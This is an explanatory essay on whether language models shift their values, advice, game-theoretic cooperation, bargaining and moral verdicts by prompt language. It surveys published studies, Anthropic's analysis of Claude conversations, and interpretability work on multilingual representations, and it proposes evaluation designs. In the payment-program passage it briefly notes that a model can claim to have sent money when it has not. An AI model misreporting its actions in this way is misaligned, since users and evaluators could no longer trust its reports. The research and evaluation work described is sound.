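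Replies in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili were also consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English. The replies originally written in English still scored better. The model's guess about the user's country can't easily explain the gap, because a user in India needs good advice as much as anyone else.

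The models' accuracy about particular places also depended on the language. One of them, Qwen3-14B, answered more than 750 factual questions about cultures in 29 regions, and its accuracy varied significantly between languages. Adding random text to the questions did not produce similar variation. A model might therefore infer a user's location correctly and still give poor local advice, because its answers about that place may be less accurate in the language of the question.

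Jain and Chopra did not state the user's location, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the model's guess about the user from other effects of language. Naming a city in each prompt, as in the earlier example of Jaipur and Leeds, would help separate them.

### Should the answers be the same?

Researchers disagree about whether such variation is a problem. Negru and colleagues found it "potentially concerning" that most of their scores did not change with the language, because this suggested that models give everyone the same cultural profile. They want models to adapt to different users. Jain and Chopra want the quality of advice to be the same in every language. These aims are compatible, since two users may need different advice that is equally good.

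The case for adaptation is that a uniform answer is not neutral. The models that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested resembled people in the same four countries whatever the language. Such a model's advice to an Indian user on how much to do for elderly parents may assume the pensions and care homes available in the Netherlands. Negru and colleagues warn that models could impose supposedly universal beliefs on users and gradually change users' values. On this view, respecting users means taking account of the obligations they actually have.

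A user's language doesn't reliably indicate their country. English, for example, is widely used in Singapore and Malaysia, whose cultures tend to put more emphasis on the group than those of Britain or the United States. Even when a model infers the right country, the user may not share the views that are common there. A gay teenager in Cairo who asks in Arabic for advice about coming out may disagree with most of the people around them, and a model that adopts the average Egyptian view would give that teenager the majority's answer. National surveys also record what people think, which is different from what they want an adviser to tell them.

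Adaptation can also turn into stereotyping. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini to describe an ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective, the answer was organising bike tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". Both models had been told to answer from a national perspective, and the exaggeration is easy to see. If a model assumes, without saying so, that a Hindi speaker wants traditional advice about marriage, the user can't easily notice or correct the assumption.

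Some judgments should not depend on local opinion. If a woman's husband has hit her, few people would think it more respectful to tell her it was her fault just because more people where she lives would blame her. A model can still adapt the rest of its reply, for example by explaining the local law and where she can get help.

This suggests that a model should adapt to the user's stated circumstances and wishes, and be much more cautious about inferring the user's values from the language they write in. If the right advice depends on the country, the model can ask where the user lives or explain how the answer varies by country.

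The models' answers about homosexuality varied much less between languages than people's views vary between countries. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the evaluator wants a model to apply the same principles everywhere or to match national opinion. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté take no position on variation caused by language alone, but when a prompt asks for a particular culture's perspective, they treat a closer match with that culture as the goal.

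| What changes the advice | If the goal is the same judgment for everyone | If the goal is to adapt to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither language nor stated country | No fault | Fault if local circumstances matter |
| Stated country only | Fault unless local circumstances justify it | No fault if it suits the user |
| Language, but only when the country is unknown | Fault | Depends on how often the guess is right |
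| Language, even when the user and country are the same | Fault | Fault |

The last row matters most for a test of value shifts because both kinds of evaluator would object to it. If a model knows that a user lives in Leeds and wants to put their career first, neither goal justifies recommending more sacrifice for the family just because the user wrote in Hindi.

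## Do models' choices change with the language, or only their stated values?

Much of the evidence consists of opinions and self-descriptions, which can mislead. Mexican-American bilinguals rated themselves lower on warmth in Spanish but still behaved warmly, so an evaluator should also look at what a model does. A researcher can compare a person's questionnaire answers with how they behave in a conversation or how much they pay. A language model produces text in every case, so its choices differ from its stated values in what the text commits it to and what happens as a result.

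| Kind of answer | Example | What happens as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model rates generosity as very important | Nothing |
| Verdict on a dilemma | It decides that a character acted wrongly | Nothing, if the character is invented |
| Choice in a game | It keeps $6 out of $10 | The software records a score |
| Advice | It tells a user to lend money to a brother | The user may lend the money |
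| Action with a tool | It sends a payment through a banking program | The money moves |

A choice in a game lies between self-report and behaviour. A model can rate both fairness and profit as very important on a questionnaire, but in a game it can't both keep and share the same $10, so in that respect the choice is like behaviour. But nobody gains or loses anything, and the model has no use for money, whereas the players in Uganda were dividing about two days' wages. A model that shares an imaginary $10 may only be describing what a decent person would do.

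Advising a real user and taking actions with tools are behaviour in the ordinary sense. A test can imitate them with an invented user or a dummy bank account, as long as nothing in the test indicates that the situation isn't real.

### Cooperation in English and Vietnamese

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran the closest counterpart to the Ugandan experiment in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. Three copies of a model played a public goods game for ten rounds, in English or Vietnamese. In each round, every player either put 10 units into a shared fund or kept them. The software multiplied the fund by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the players. Each contribution therefore left the contributor 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 units worse off and gave each of the other two players 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7.

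The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The prompt described each player as either cooperative or selfish. Selfish players contributed at most about 2% of the time in either language. Cooperative players contributed more in English, by as much as 29 percentage points. The difference between languages was largest for GPT-4o and almost zero for Mistral Large.

These results are weak evidence. The researchers averaged results over only 6 to 10 games for each model and condition, and players in the same game respond to one another, so each game is closer to one observation than to thirty. The researchers also did not report significance tests for the difference between languages or test other wordings of the prompt.

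The prompt also included the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your personal payoff". A model that contributes less in Vietnamese may be following this instruction more closely rather than caring less about the other players. The same sentence included an instruction to consider the others' likely strategies, which gave the model a reason to act on what it expected them to do. In the first round, players contributed roughly 40 to 60% of the time across conditions, and contributions then fell faster in Vietnamese. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models interpreted early free-riding more pessimistically in that language. If so, the models' expectations changed, and a dictator game, which the researchers did not run, might have shown no difference.

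Many of the same researchers then ran a much larger experiment with a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*). In each round, two suspects each choose whether to cooperate with each other or defect. If both cooperate, each receives a penalty of 2. If both defect, each receives 6. If only one defects, that suspect receives 0 and the other 10. Defecting always reduces a suspect's own penalty in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

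Each of five models played ten rounds against a copy of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the units but not the incentives, so a player who cares only about the penalties should behave the same way with every multiplier. The models made 200,000 decisions in total.

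The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the numbers as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. Low cooperation in those languages could come from this confusing goal, so the table omits both. It shows how often each model cooperated, averaged over the published rates for the ten scales.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 43.4% | 23.5% |
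| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79.8% | 66.1% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71.1% | 72.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.2% | 36.5% | 46.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 73.5% | 79.5% | 84.0% |

The Claude and GPT models cooperated less in Vietnamese than in English, as older models from the same companies had in the public goods game. Grok and Gemini cooperated more. Across all five languages, language alone explained only 1.5% of the variation between conditions, while the combination of model and language explained 17.0%. Language clearly matters, but the claim that Vietnamese makes models less cooperative would be wrong for two of these five models, and a third barely changed.

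Changing the units shows which of these differences are stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less in Vietnamese than in English at all ten scales, but GPT-5.4 Nano's difference between English and French reversed between two of them. With the original penalties, the model cooperated 86% of the time in English and 55% in French. With penalties a hundredth of the size, it cooperated 45% of the time in English and 75% in French. An evaluator who used only one of these two scales would have learned little about how GPT-5.4 Nano values cooperation.

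Han and colleagues also found that, for every model, the effect of the scale depended on the language, even after they corrected for multiple comparisons. However, they used only one version of the prompt in each language, so the differences could come from how those prompts were worded.

It is also unclear how the models interpreted the choice. As in the public goods game, the prompt described each player as cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time when described as cooperative and 80% of the time when described as selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that the story is ambiguous, since a cooperative suspect might cooperate with the police. If a translation makes one reading more natural, a model could change its choice without changing the weight it gives its partner's interests.

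Another possible cause is what each model expects its partner to do. Each model played against a copy that used the same language, so if both copies became slightly more suspicious in Vietnamese, each would give the other more reason to defect. For four of the five models, the next choice depended much more on the model's own previous choice than on its partner's. For Claude the two mattered almost equally, so retaliation could explain more of its large difference between English and Vietnamese. A partner that follows the same script in both languages would prevent this mutual effect. This study did not include a dictator game either.

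### Bargaining in Indian languages

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested negotiation in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi. Four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) played three different games against one another, in every pairing and in both roles. With 30 repetitions of each setup, this gave 4,320 runs.

In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to divide a sum, and both players get nothing if they fail to agree. The table shows the average first offer and how often the second player accepted a proposal.

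| Language | First offer, out of 100 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, but not in Hindi. Offers in Punjabi were significantly lower than in each of the other three languages. The researchers then repeated this game with two new wordings of the language instruction and a third version written in the target language. Again, offers were lowest in Punjabi, and acceptance fell in Gujarati and Punjabi.

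Most of the prompt was in English in every game, but for the Indian languages it included the line "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." The English games had no such line, and telling a model to bargain may itself encourage it to haggle. This could explain why negotiations lasted longer in all three Indian languages, but not why offers were lower in Punjabi than in Hindi and Gujarati, because those games included the same line.

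The fall in acceptance may overstate how often negotiations failed. The two players' average payoffs add up to 98.3 in English and 96.7 in Punjabi. If they were dividing 100 units and got nothing without a deal, about 98% of the English games and 97% of the Punjabi games ended in agreement, as did about 94% of the Gujarati games. The acceptance rate is probably lower because it doesn't count games in which the second player made a counteroffer and the first accepted it.

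A lower offer can mean that the proposer cares less about the other player, or that it expects the other player to settle for less. Sinha and colleagues did not run a dictator game, which could separate these explanations.

In the other two games, who got what changed less between languages. When one model sold an item to another, prices did not differ significantly between languages, although negotiations took longer in Punjabi than in English. When models exchanged resources, they traded about 16% more in the Indian languages than in English but ended with almost the same payoffs. The differences in negotiation length and trade size remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the researchers tested other wordings only for the ultimatum game. The larger trades appeared in all three Indian languages, so the extra line in the prompt could have caused them.

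Averages can hide changes in one model, though. As a seller, GPT-4o got 19.1 to 20.0 units above its minimum price in English, depending on its opponent, but only 13.3 to 16.5 in Gujarati. It may have been more generous in Gujarati, or it may have bargained less well. An evaluator could test this by instructing the model to get the highest price it can in both languages. If it still does worse in Gujarati, weaker ability is the more likely cause.

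### How far a system prompt can move a dictator game

The prompt can influence the result even in a dictator game. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) measured this influence in *Benevolent Dictators?*, but did not compare languages. They asked eight models to divide $10 with another participant under eight different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. One system prompt was empty, three were very short, and four came from real products. The researchers asked each of ten neutral versions of the question ten times, giving up to 100 answers for each model and system prompt.

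Most models usually split the money equally. People give away about 28% on average, according to a review that Einwiller and colleagues cite. The short system prompts generally made little difference, but DeepSeek's product prompt made several models noticeably more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt from Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a similar effect on those two models. Claude 3 Haiku kept close to an equal split whatever the system prompt. Gemini was also far more generous when the money was in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", another name for the same currency.

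An evaluator could use these differences within English as the margin for comparing languages. The evaluator also has to choose a language for the system prompt. Leaving it in English keeps some English in every condition, while translating it adds another text whose wording may affect the result. Running the game with an empty system prompt, an English one and a translated one would show how much this choice matters.

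A model might also give $5 in every language because an equal split is the obvious answer, even if it cares about the recipient more in one language than in another. The evaluator can test this by raising the cost of giving. In the ordinary game, each dollar the recipient gets costs the model a dollar. If the model stops sharing when that cost reaches $1.50 in English but $3 in Hindi, it gives the recipient's interests more weight in Hindi, although the ordinary game showed no difference. Asking the model to divide money between its user and a stranger would be better still, because the user has a use for the money.

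### Do verdicts on dilemmas change when the reasons don't?

Dilemmas let an evaluator test trade-offs that don't involve money or guesses about another player. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open-weight models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and compared the models' verdicts with human ones, scoring perfect agreement as 1. For one set of dilemmas, people had given their verdicts separately in each of the six languages, so translation could not favour English. The models still matched people best in English, at 0.75, and worst in Hindi, at 0.32. Arabic scored 0.47, while Russian, Chinese and Spanish all scored between 0.57 and 0.63.

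These scores measure how well the models agree with people, not what the models value. A model could score badly in Hindi because it applies the moral views of English speakers, because it has unusual views of its own in Hindi, or because it misunderstands the dilemmas. Misunderstanding seems quite likely, given how low the Hindi score is. For comparison, a model that always gives the same answer would score 0.33 if there were two possible answers and people chose each equally often. On a set of dilemmas that originated in Chinese, the models did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Russian values don't obviously explain that result.

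Farid and colleagues found that the reasons behind the verdicts were much more similar across languages than the verdicts themselves. They used another model to classify each explanation by the moral theory it relied on. Utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi. In Hindi, the most common was deontology, which judges an action by duties and rules. The researchers conclude that language changes models' judgments more than it changes their moral reasoning.

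The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The differences in verdicts come from all 13 models, but the explanations come only from Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best average score. A strong model may be more consistent across languages than a weak one in both its reasoning and its verdicts. A fair test would compare Qwen3.5-27B's explanations with its own verdicts.

Even then, similar explanations would not prove that its values were the same. "This would cause the least harm" is a utilitarian reason whether the harm is to a daughter or to her parents' reputation. As with the loan to a brother, an evaluator could check by gradually increasing one of the harms in both languages until the verdict changes.

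### Comparing what a model says with what it chooses

An evaluator needs to know how stable a model's self-reports and choices are before concluding that it doesn't act on its stated values. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with four small models in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*. For self-reports, each model read 40 short descriptions of people and rated how similar it was to each person. For choices, it chose between two actions that reflected different values in each of 1,613 scenarios. Each model answered every question ten times, and the table shows how often its answers changed.

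| Model | Self-descriptions that changed | Choices of action that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |

For three of the four models, choices were much more stable than self-descriptions. Part of the reason may be that the questionnaire offered six answers and the scenarios only two, so a model could change its self-description just by moving from 4 to 5. Repeating a question exactly can also make a model look more stable than it is. Mistral-7B never changed a self-description under identical prompts, but it kept only about 21% of its answers when the prompt changed slightly. Choices can also depend on the order of the options. Llama-3-8B tended to pick the second option, and it chose the same action only 44.6% of the time when the options were reordered.

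Du and colleagues did not test whether each model's choices matched its stated values, and they describe that gap as a problem that researchers have yet to address adequately. Their results show why it would be easy to get wrong. Random variation weakens the correlation between two measures, even when the same values lie behind both:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-reports × reliability of choices)

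A model can seem to act on its stated values less in one language just because its answers in that language are less stable. Suppose a model's stated values and choices have a true correlation of 0.9 in both English and Hindi. The observed correlation also depends on the reliability of each measure, which is 1 for a measure with no random variation and 0 for one that is entirely random. If both measures have a reliability of 0.9 in English, the observed correlation there is 0.81. If the reliability in Hindi is only 0.4 for stated values and 0.8 for choices, the observed correlation falls to 0.51.

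None of these six studies reports whether a model's stated values and what it gives up for them change together between the same two languages. That comparison would come closest to the research on bilinguals' warmth. Farid and colleagues had much of the material for it. They gave their models a questionnaire about moral values as well as the dilemmas, but put those results in an appendix because earlier research had found such answers unreliable. Their main analysis related the models' choices to the values of human respondents, not to the models' own stated values. Du and colleagues measured both stated values and choices but did not compare languages.

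None of the six studies tested actions with tools either. An evaluator could do so by letting a model manage a household budget through a payment program. Suppose the user has £500 left and asks the model to divide it between her own savings and her parents' heating bill. The English and Hindi prompts would give the same city, incomes and size of bill. The evaluator would separately ask the model to rate how important it is to support one's parents. Each cell below shows an invented result in English, then in Hindi.

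| Stated importance, from 0 to 100 | Amount sent to the parents | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 60, then 80 | £200, then £200 | Only the self-description changed |
| 60, then 60 | £200, then £320 | The questionnaire missed a change in the choice |
| 60, then 80 | £200, then £320 | Both changed in the same direction |
| 60, then 50 | £200, then £320 | The self-description changed in the wrong direction |

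The evaluator would need to repeat the test with different families, sums and needs. Some versions should replace the parents with a stranger in equal need. If the model also sends the stranger £120 more in Hindi, it has become more generous in general or less concerned about the user's savings, and family duty explains little of the change. The evaluator should also take the amounts from the payment program's records, because a model can tell the user in either language that it has sent money when it hasn't.

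## In real conversations, does the language change the tone or the judgment?

A test with an invented household can vary only the language, but it can't show how a model responds when people ask about their own lives. Anthropic's July 2026 study covered 309,815 real conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. In each one, the user gave Claude a subjective task, meaning one with no single correct answer. The conversations were split equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with about 5,200 for each combination of model and language, or 15,500 for each language.

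The researchers started with the 3,307 values Huang and colleagues had found in earlier conversations, and grouped similar ones by hand until 339 were left. Claude then read every conversation and marked each of the 339 as present or absent in the replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the researchers could control for them.

### From 339 labels to four axes

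Comparing 339 labels across 20 languages would produce 6,780 separate figures. Anthropic instead looked for labels that tend to occur together. Claude often also marked warm replies as encouraging and positive, and less often as rigorous and accurate, so one axis from warmth to rigour can summarise these five labels.

The invented example below shows a simplified calculation for one reply. The expected figure is how often the label appears in conversations with a similar task, topic and user. The weight is how strongly the label counts towards warmth (positive) or rigour (negative).

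| Label | Expected | In this reply | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Encouragement | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Rigour | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The contributions add up to 0.40, so this reply is on the warm side. Averaging the positions of all the Hindi conversations gives a position for Hindi. Anthropic found four main axes.

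| Axis | Typical labels at each end | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences; responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement; accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking; brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
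| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility; results orientation, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

Languages differed most on warmth or rigour and on candour or execution.

The four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Language could explain a much smaller share. The other 85% could include changes that the axes miss. For each axis, about 250 to 280 of the labels contributed less than average. If family duty and independence were among them on all four axes, Claude could weigh the two quite differently in Hindi without much effect on any of its four positions.

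In Anthropic's comparison of the three models, Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14, so they were 0.38 apart. If the positions follow bell curves, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. A much smaller difference between languages could be statistically significant even though no user would notice it. With 15,500 independent conversations in each language, a difference of just over 0.02 standard deviations would be enough.

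### Which labels could change a verdict?

Some labels mainly describe manner, since a reply can be warm, playful or brief and still recommend the same thing. Others are more likely to affect the advice itself, such as harm reduction, or accuracy when it leads Claude to correct a false assumption. Encouragement could do either, because "you've clearly worked hard on this" is only kind, but "you're ready to launch" is a judgment. Brevity can also change the advice if Claude leaves out a warning.

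Language mattered a lot on the axis from warmth to rigour, where warmth is mostly a matter of manner and rigour mostly a matter of substance. Responses in a language can therefore shift towards warmth either because their manner is warmer or because their substance is less rigorous, as these invented figures show.

| | Warm replies | Replies that correct the user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 30% | 40% | −10 |
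| Hindi, if only the wording is warmer | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Hindi, if Claude corrects less | 30% | 20% | 10 |

Both versions of Hindi give the same result, but only the second deprives users of corrections. Anthropic's descriptions suggest that the real difference is a mix of the two. In Hindi and Arabic, warmth meant polite language, humour and affirming people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, rigour meant challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Publishing the rate of each behaviour in each language would show how much each contributes.

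The other axes need similar care, since The Decoder reports that candour and execution could appear in the same conversation, as could depth and brevity. So Indonesian replies might lean towards execution because they contain more practical steps, even if they are as candid as Dutch ones.

Like Huang and colleagues' counts, these labels record only expressed values. Claude also never had the same conversation in two languages, so the study alone can't identify a value shift. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the study does not imply that Claude "intrinsically holds values".

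### Could the users or the labels explain it?

People who use Claude in Hindi may differ from those who use it in Russian in ways that the controls don't capture. Two users can match on task (feedback on a plan), topic (a small business) and stated wish for independence, but one may be a student doing a class exercise while the other is about to borrow money. Claude should be more cautious with the second. Anthropic acknowledges that age, profession and region might influence replies, either because users mention them or because they affect how users write.

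How often Claude corrects users also depends on how often their messages contain errors. Suppose 40% of Russian business plans and 20% of Hindi ones contain a false assumption, and Claude corrects 90% of these in both languages. It will correct 36% of the Russian plans and 18% of the Hindi ones, even though it treats every plan the same way. To control for this, the researchers would need to know which plans contained errors, which a topic label doesn't show.

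Controlling for users' values could also hide part of a real effect. A warm first reply from Claude may lead the user to write more warmly. If Claude then records the user as friendly, the calculation counts some of Claude's warmth as a response to the user.

The labels may be less reliable in some languages than in others. According to The Decoder, Sonnet 4.6 assigned all of them and was also one of the three models under study. An ordinary polite reply in Hindi uses respectful verb forms. If Sonnet 4.6 labels these forms as warmth, Hindi replies will look warmer than they feel to a native speaker. A model that tends to soften criticism in Hindi might also miss softened criticism in the replies it labels.

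Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. Translation is a good check because it keeps the content roughly the same. Suppose Sonnet 4.6 places English conversations 0.05 standard deviations closer to warmth after they are translated into Hindi, and places real Hindi conversations 0.15 closer than English ones. Then about a third of the difference could come from the labelling or the translation. However, a translated English reply may lack expressions that Claude uses when it writes in Hindi, so the test could miss errors that Sonnet 4.6 makes in labelling those expressions.

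Anthropic also trusts the method because its results match people's impressions of the models. Sonnet 4.6 came out as warm, as the company had described it at launch, and users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more. The Decoder points out that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. The match also concerns differences between models, so it is weak evidence that the method measures differences between languages accurately.

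### One business plan, in Hindi and in Russian

Anthropic illustrates the possible consequences with a hypothetical example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They might come away with different impressions of the plan's quality because Claude framed its assessment differently. The Week mistakenly describes this as something Anthropic saw.

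To see what could differ, suppose both users live in Dubai and want to put their savings into a café. Both assume they will get 120 customers a day. Each customer brings in $3 after the cost of ingredients, the café opens 26 days a month, and rent and wages come to $7,800 a month.

Monthly profit = 120 × $3 × 26 − $7,800 = $1,560

The plan gives no evidence that the café will get 120 customers. The café needs 100 to break even and would lose $780 a month with 90. In Russian, Claude points this out and advises the user not to sign a lease until they have tested demand. The Hindi reply could differ in several ways.

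| Invented Hindi reply | Warning about customer numbers | Advice on the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the menu, then makes the same points | Yes | Wait |
| Praises the menu and suggests a trial stall first | No | Wait |
| Praises the menu, mentions the risk and encourages the user to go ahead | Yes | Sign |
| Praises the menu and encourages the user to go ahead | No | Sign |

The first reply differs from the Russian one only in tone. The second gives the same advice but omits the reason, so the user may see no harm in skipping the trial. In the third, Claude notices the risk and still recommends signing, which suggests that it gives the user's savings less weight. The fourth could have the same cause, or Claude may have missed the problem in Hindi.

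The first reply can still mislead a user who reads the opening praise as approval. An evaluator can check by asking Hindi and Russian speakers what they think Claude advised. If Hindi speakers misunderstand more often, Claude should state its advice more clearly in Hindi, even though its judgment is sound.

### Measuring content and tone separately

Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, separately measured how consistent models' information and empathy were across languages. They gave 12 models the same prompts in English and 30 other languages, machine-translated the non-English replies into English, and compared each with the same model's English reply.

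To measure information, they asked 150 factual questions on subjects such as chemistry and African history. Another AI model split each reply into individual claims and checked whether the other reply supported them. Checking in both directions matters because a short reply can be accurate but incomplete. If an English reply makes ten claims and a Hindi reply makes only four of them, all of the Hindi claims have support but only 40% of the English ones do. The score combines the two proportions:

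2 × 1 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.57

To measure empathy, Gupta and colleagues used 100 Reddit posts from a collection of mental health conversations. Software judged whether each reply expressed an emotion such as compassion, acknowledged the person's situation, and explored their feelings further. Two replies counted as consistent only if they matched on all three. The table shows average scores across the 30 languages, where 1 is perfect consistency with English.

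| Model | Information | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Aya was much less consistent than Gemini on information but slightly more consistent on empathy, so an evaluator can't infer a model's consistency on one from its consistency on the other. Between Romance languages, such as Spanish, and Dravidian languages, such as Tamil, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.74 to 0.60 on information and from 0.88 to 0.79 on empathy. Aya's fell further, from 0.61 to 0.06 on information and from 0.73 to 0.43 on empathy. The drop to 0.06 on factual questions almost certainly reflects weak ability in Dravidian languages.

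GPT-4o's higher score for empathy doesn't show that its tone is steadier than its content. A model that expresses compassion, acknowledges the situation and asks a question in every reply will score 1 for empathy even if it is far more effusive in one language. Translation alone lowers the information score. English replies that the researchers translated into ten languages and back scored only 0.86 to 0.94 against the originals. That check reused the same replies, so it doesn't show how much two separate English answers would differ.

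Native speakers of ten languages rated the translations 4.26 out of 5 on average for preserving information. Gupta and colleagues left a similar check of empathy to future work because it would require experts in therapeutic communication, so some of the apparent differences in empathy may come from the translation software. The factual questions and the Reddit posts were separate sets of prompts, so the study can't show whether a warmer reply tends to contain less information. The models are now well behind current ones, and they weren't asked for verdicts.

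### A blinded test of the verdict

A test of Claude's judgment could adapt this method by scoring each reply's tone, warnings and verdict. The evaluator would write perhaps 100 requests for advice about business plans, loans and other decisions, and put a known flaw in half of them. Human translators would put each request into Hindi and Russian, keeping the city and the facts about the user the same. This would remove the differences between users that complicate Anthropic's study.

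The evaluator would collect replies to both versions and have them all translated into English. An editor who doesn't know which language each reply was written in would then remove greetings, praise and jokes, and reduce each reply to its recommendation, reasons and warnings.

Editing for tone can remove part of the judgment. "You might think a little about customer numbers" sounds like a minor suggestion in English, but the Hindi original may be a conventional way to raise a serious objection. Native speakers should first read the original replies and rate how serious each warning is. They can also rate the warmth of the replies at the same time. The editor should then keep each warning as serious as the native speakers rated it.

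Separate judges would then read only the edited versions. One group would rate the verdict, from "abandon the plan" to "go ahead", and another would check the warnings against a list the evaluator drew up in advance. This prevents a judge who has just seen three warnings from assuming the verdict must be negative. The judges should also guess whether each reply was originally in Hindi or Russian. If they are right much more than half the time, the editing has not hidden the language, and the judges' expectations about that language could affect their ratings.

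If Hindi replies are warmer but the verdicts and warnings match within a margin set beforehand, the language has changed only the tone. If warnings are missing in Hindi, the evaluator can ask Claude directly about the flaw, as with the herbal remedy. The most interesting result would be the same warnings with a more favourable verdict in Hindi. The evaluator could then lower the expected number of customers in the café plan until Claude advises against signing the lease. Suppose it does so below 100 customers in Russian but only below 85 in Hindi, and similar gaps appear for loans and other risky decisions. Claude would then be accepting a greater risk to the user's savings in Hindi, which a difference in politeness can't explain.

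## Can a model's internal workings show which kind of shift occurred?

A blinded comparison of replies might show that Claude gives the same warnings in Hindi and Russian but a more favourable verdict in Hindi. It can't show where in the model's computation the two runs start to differ. Researchers with a model's weights can look for this point by recording the numbers the model computes between reading a question and writing a reply.

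A model does this computation in a series of steps called layers. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 of them. For each piece of text, the model keeps a long list of numbers (2,560 in Gemma's case), and each layer adds something to the list:

state after a layer = state before it + what the layer adds

These states are the model's internal representations. The model turns the last layer's state into probabilities for the next piece of text.

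A probe is a simple formula that estimates one thing from a state, such as whether an action is lawful. Suppose states had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for lawful actions and (1, 2) for unlawful ones. The probe could then classify an action as lawful if the first number is above 3. The difference between the two averages, (4, 0), is called a direction. Steering means adding some multiple of a direction to a state while the model runs, to see whether the reply changes. For example, adding (4, 0) to the state (2, 7) gives (6, 7).

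These tools suggest two inferences for telling the kinds of shift apart, though both can fail. If a model represents a value the same way in every language, and its answers diverge only in the last layers as it chooses words, the shift looks expressive. If the representation itself differs, it looks like a value shift. Research on translation and facts makes this approach attractive.

### How models put facts into a language

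In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can handle a word's meaning separately from its language. They had Llama 2 7B translate "lemon" from French to Chinese in one run and "book" from German to Italian in another. They then used activation patching, copying a state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

| Layer at which they copied the state | What the first run produced |
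|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

The copied state carried the choice of Italian from layer 12, but the meaning "book" only from about layer 17. The model also translated better when the researchers gave it the average of one concept's states across several languages. That would be surprising if each language had a separate version of the concept.

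Models seem to recall facts in a partly shared form too. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found that models represent the subject of a question in much the same way across languages, but extract the answer differently depending on the language. In models of the usual chatbot design, the internal state encoded what the question asked for before it encoded the output language. Dumas and colleagues had found the opposite order, so there is no fixed layer at which models switch from representing meaning to choosing wording.

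Errors can therefore arise in a model's later layers. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 2 was asked in Chinese about the capital of Canada. Its middle layers contained "Ottawa", in English, but it answered "Toronto" in Chinese. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that such cases were a minority of errors for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. In 21.7% of its errors, the right answer appeared in English in the middle layers but didn't reach the output, while in the other 78.3% the model never retrieved the right answer.

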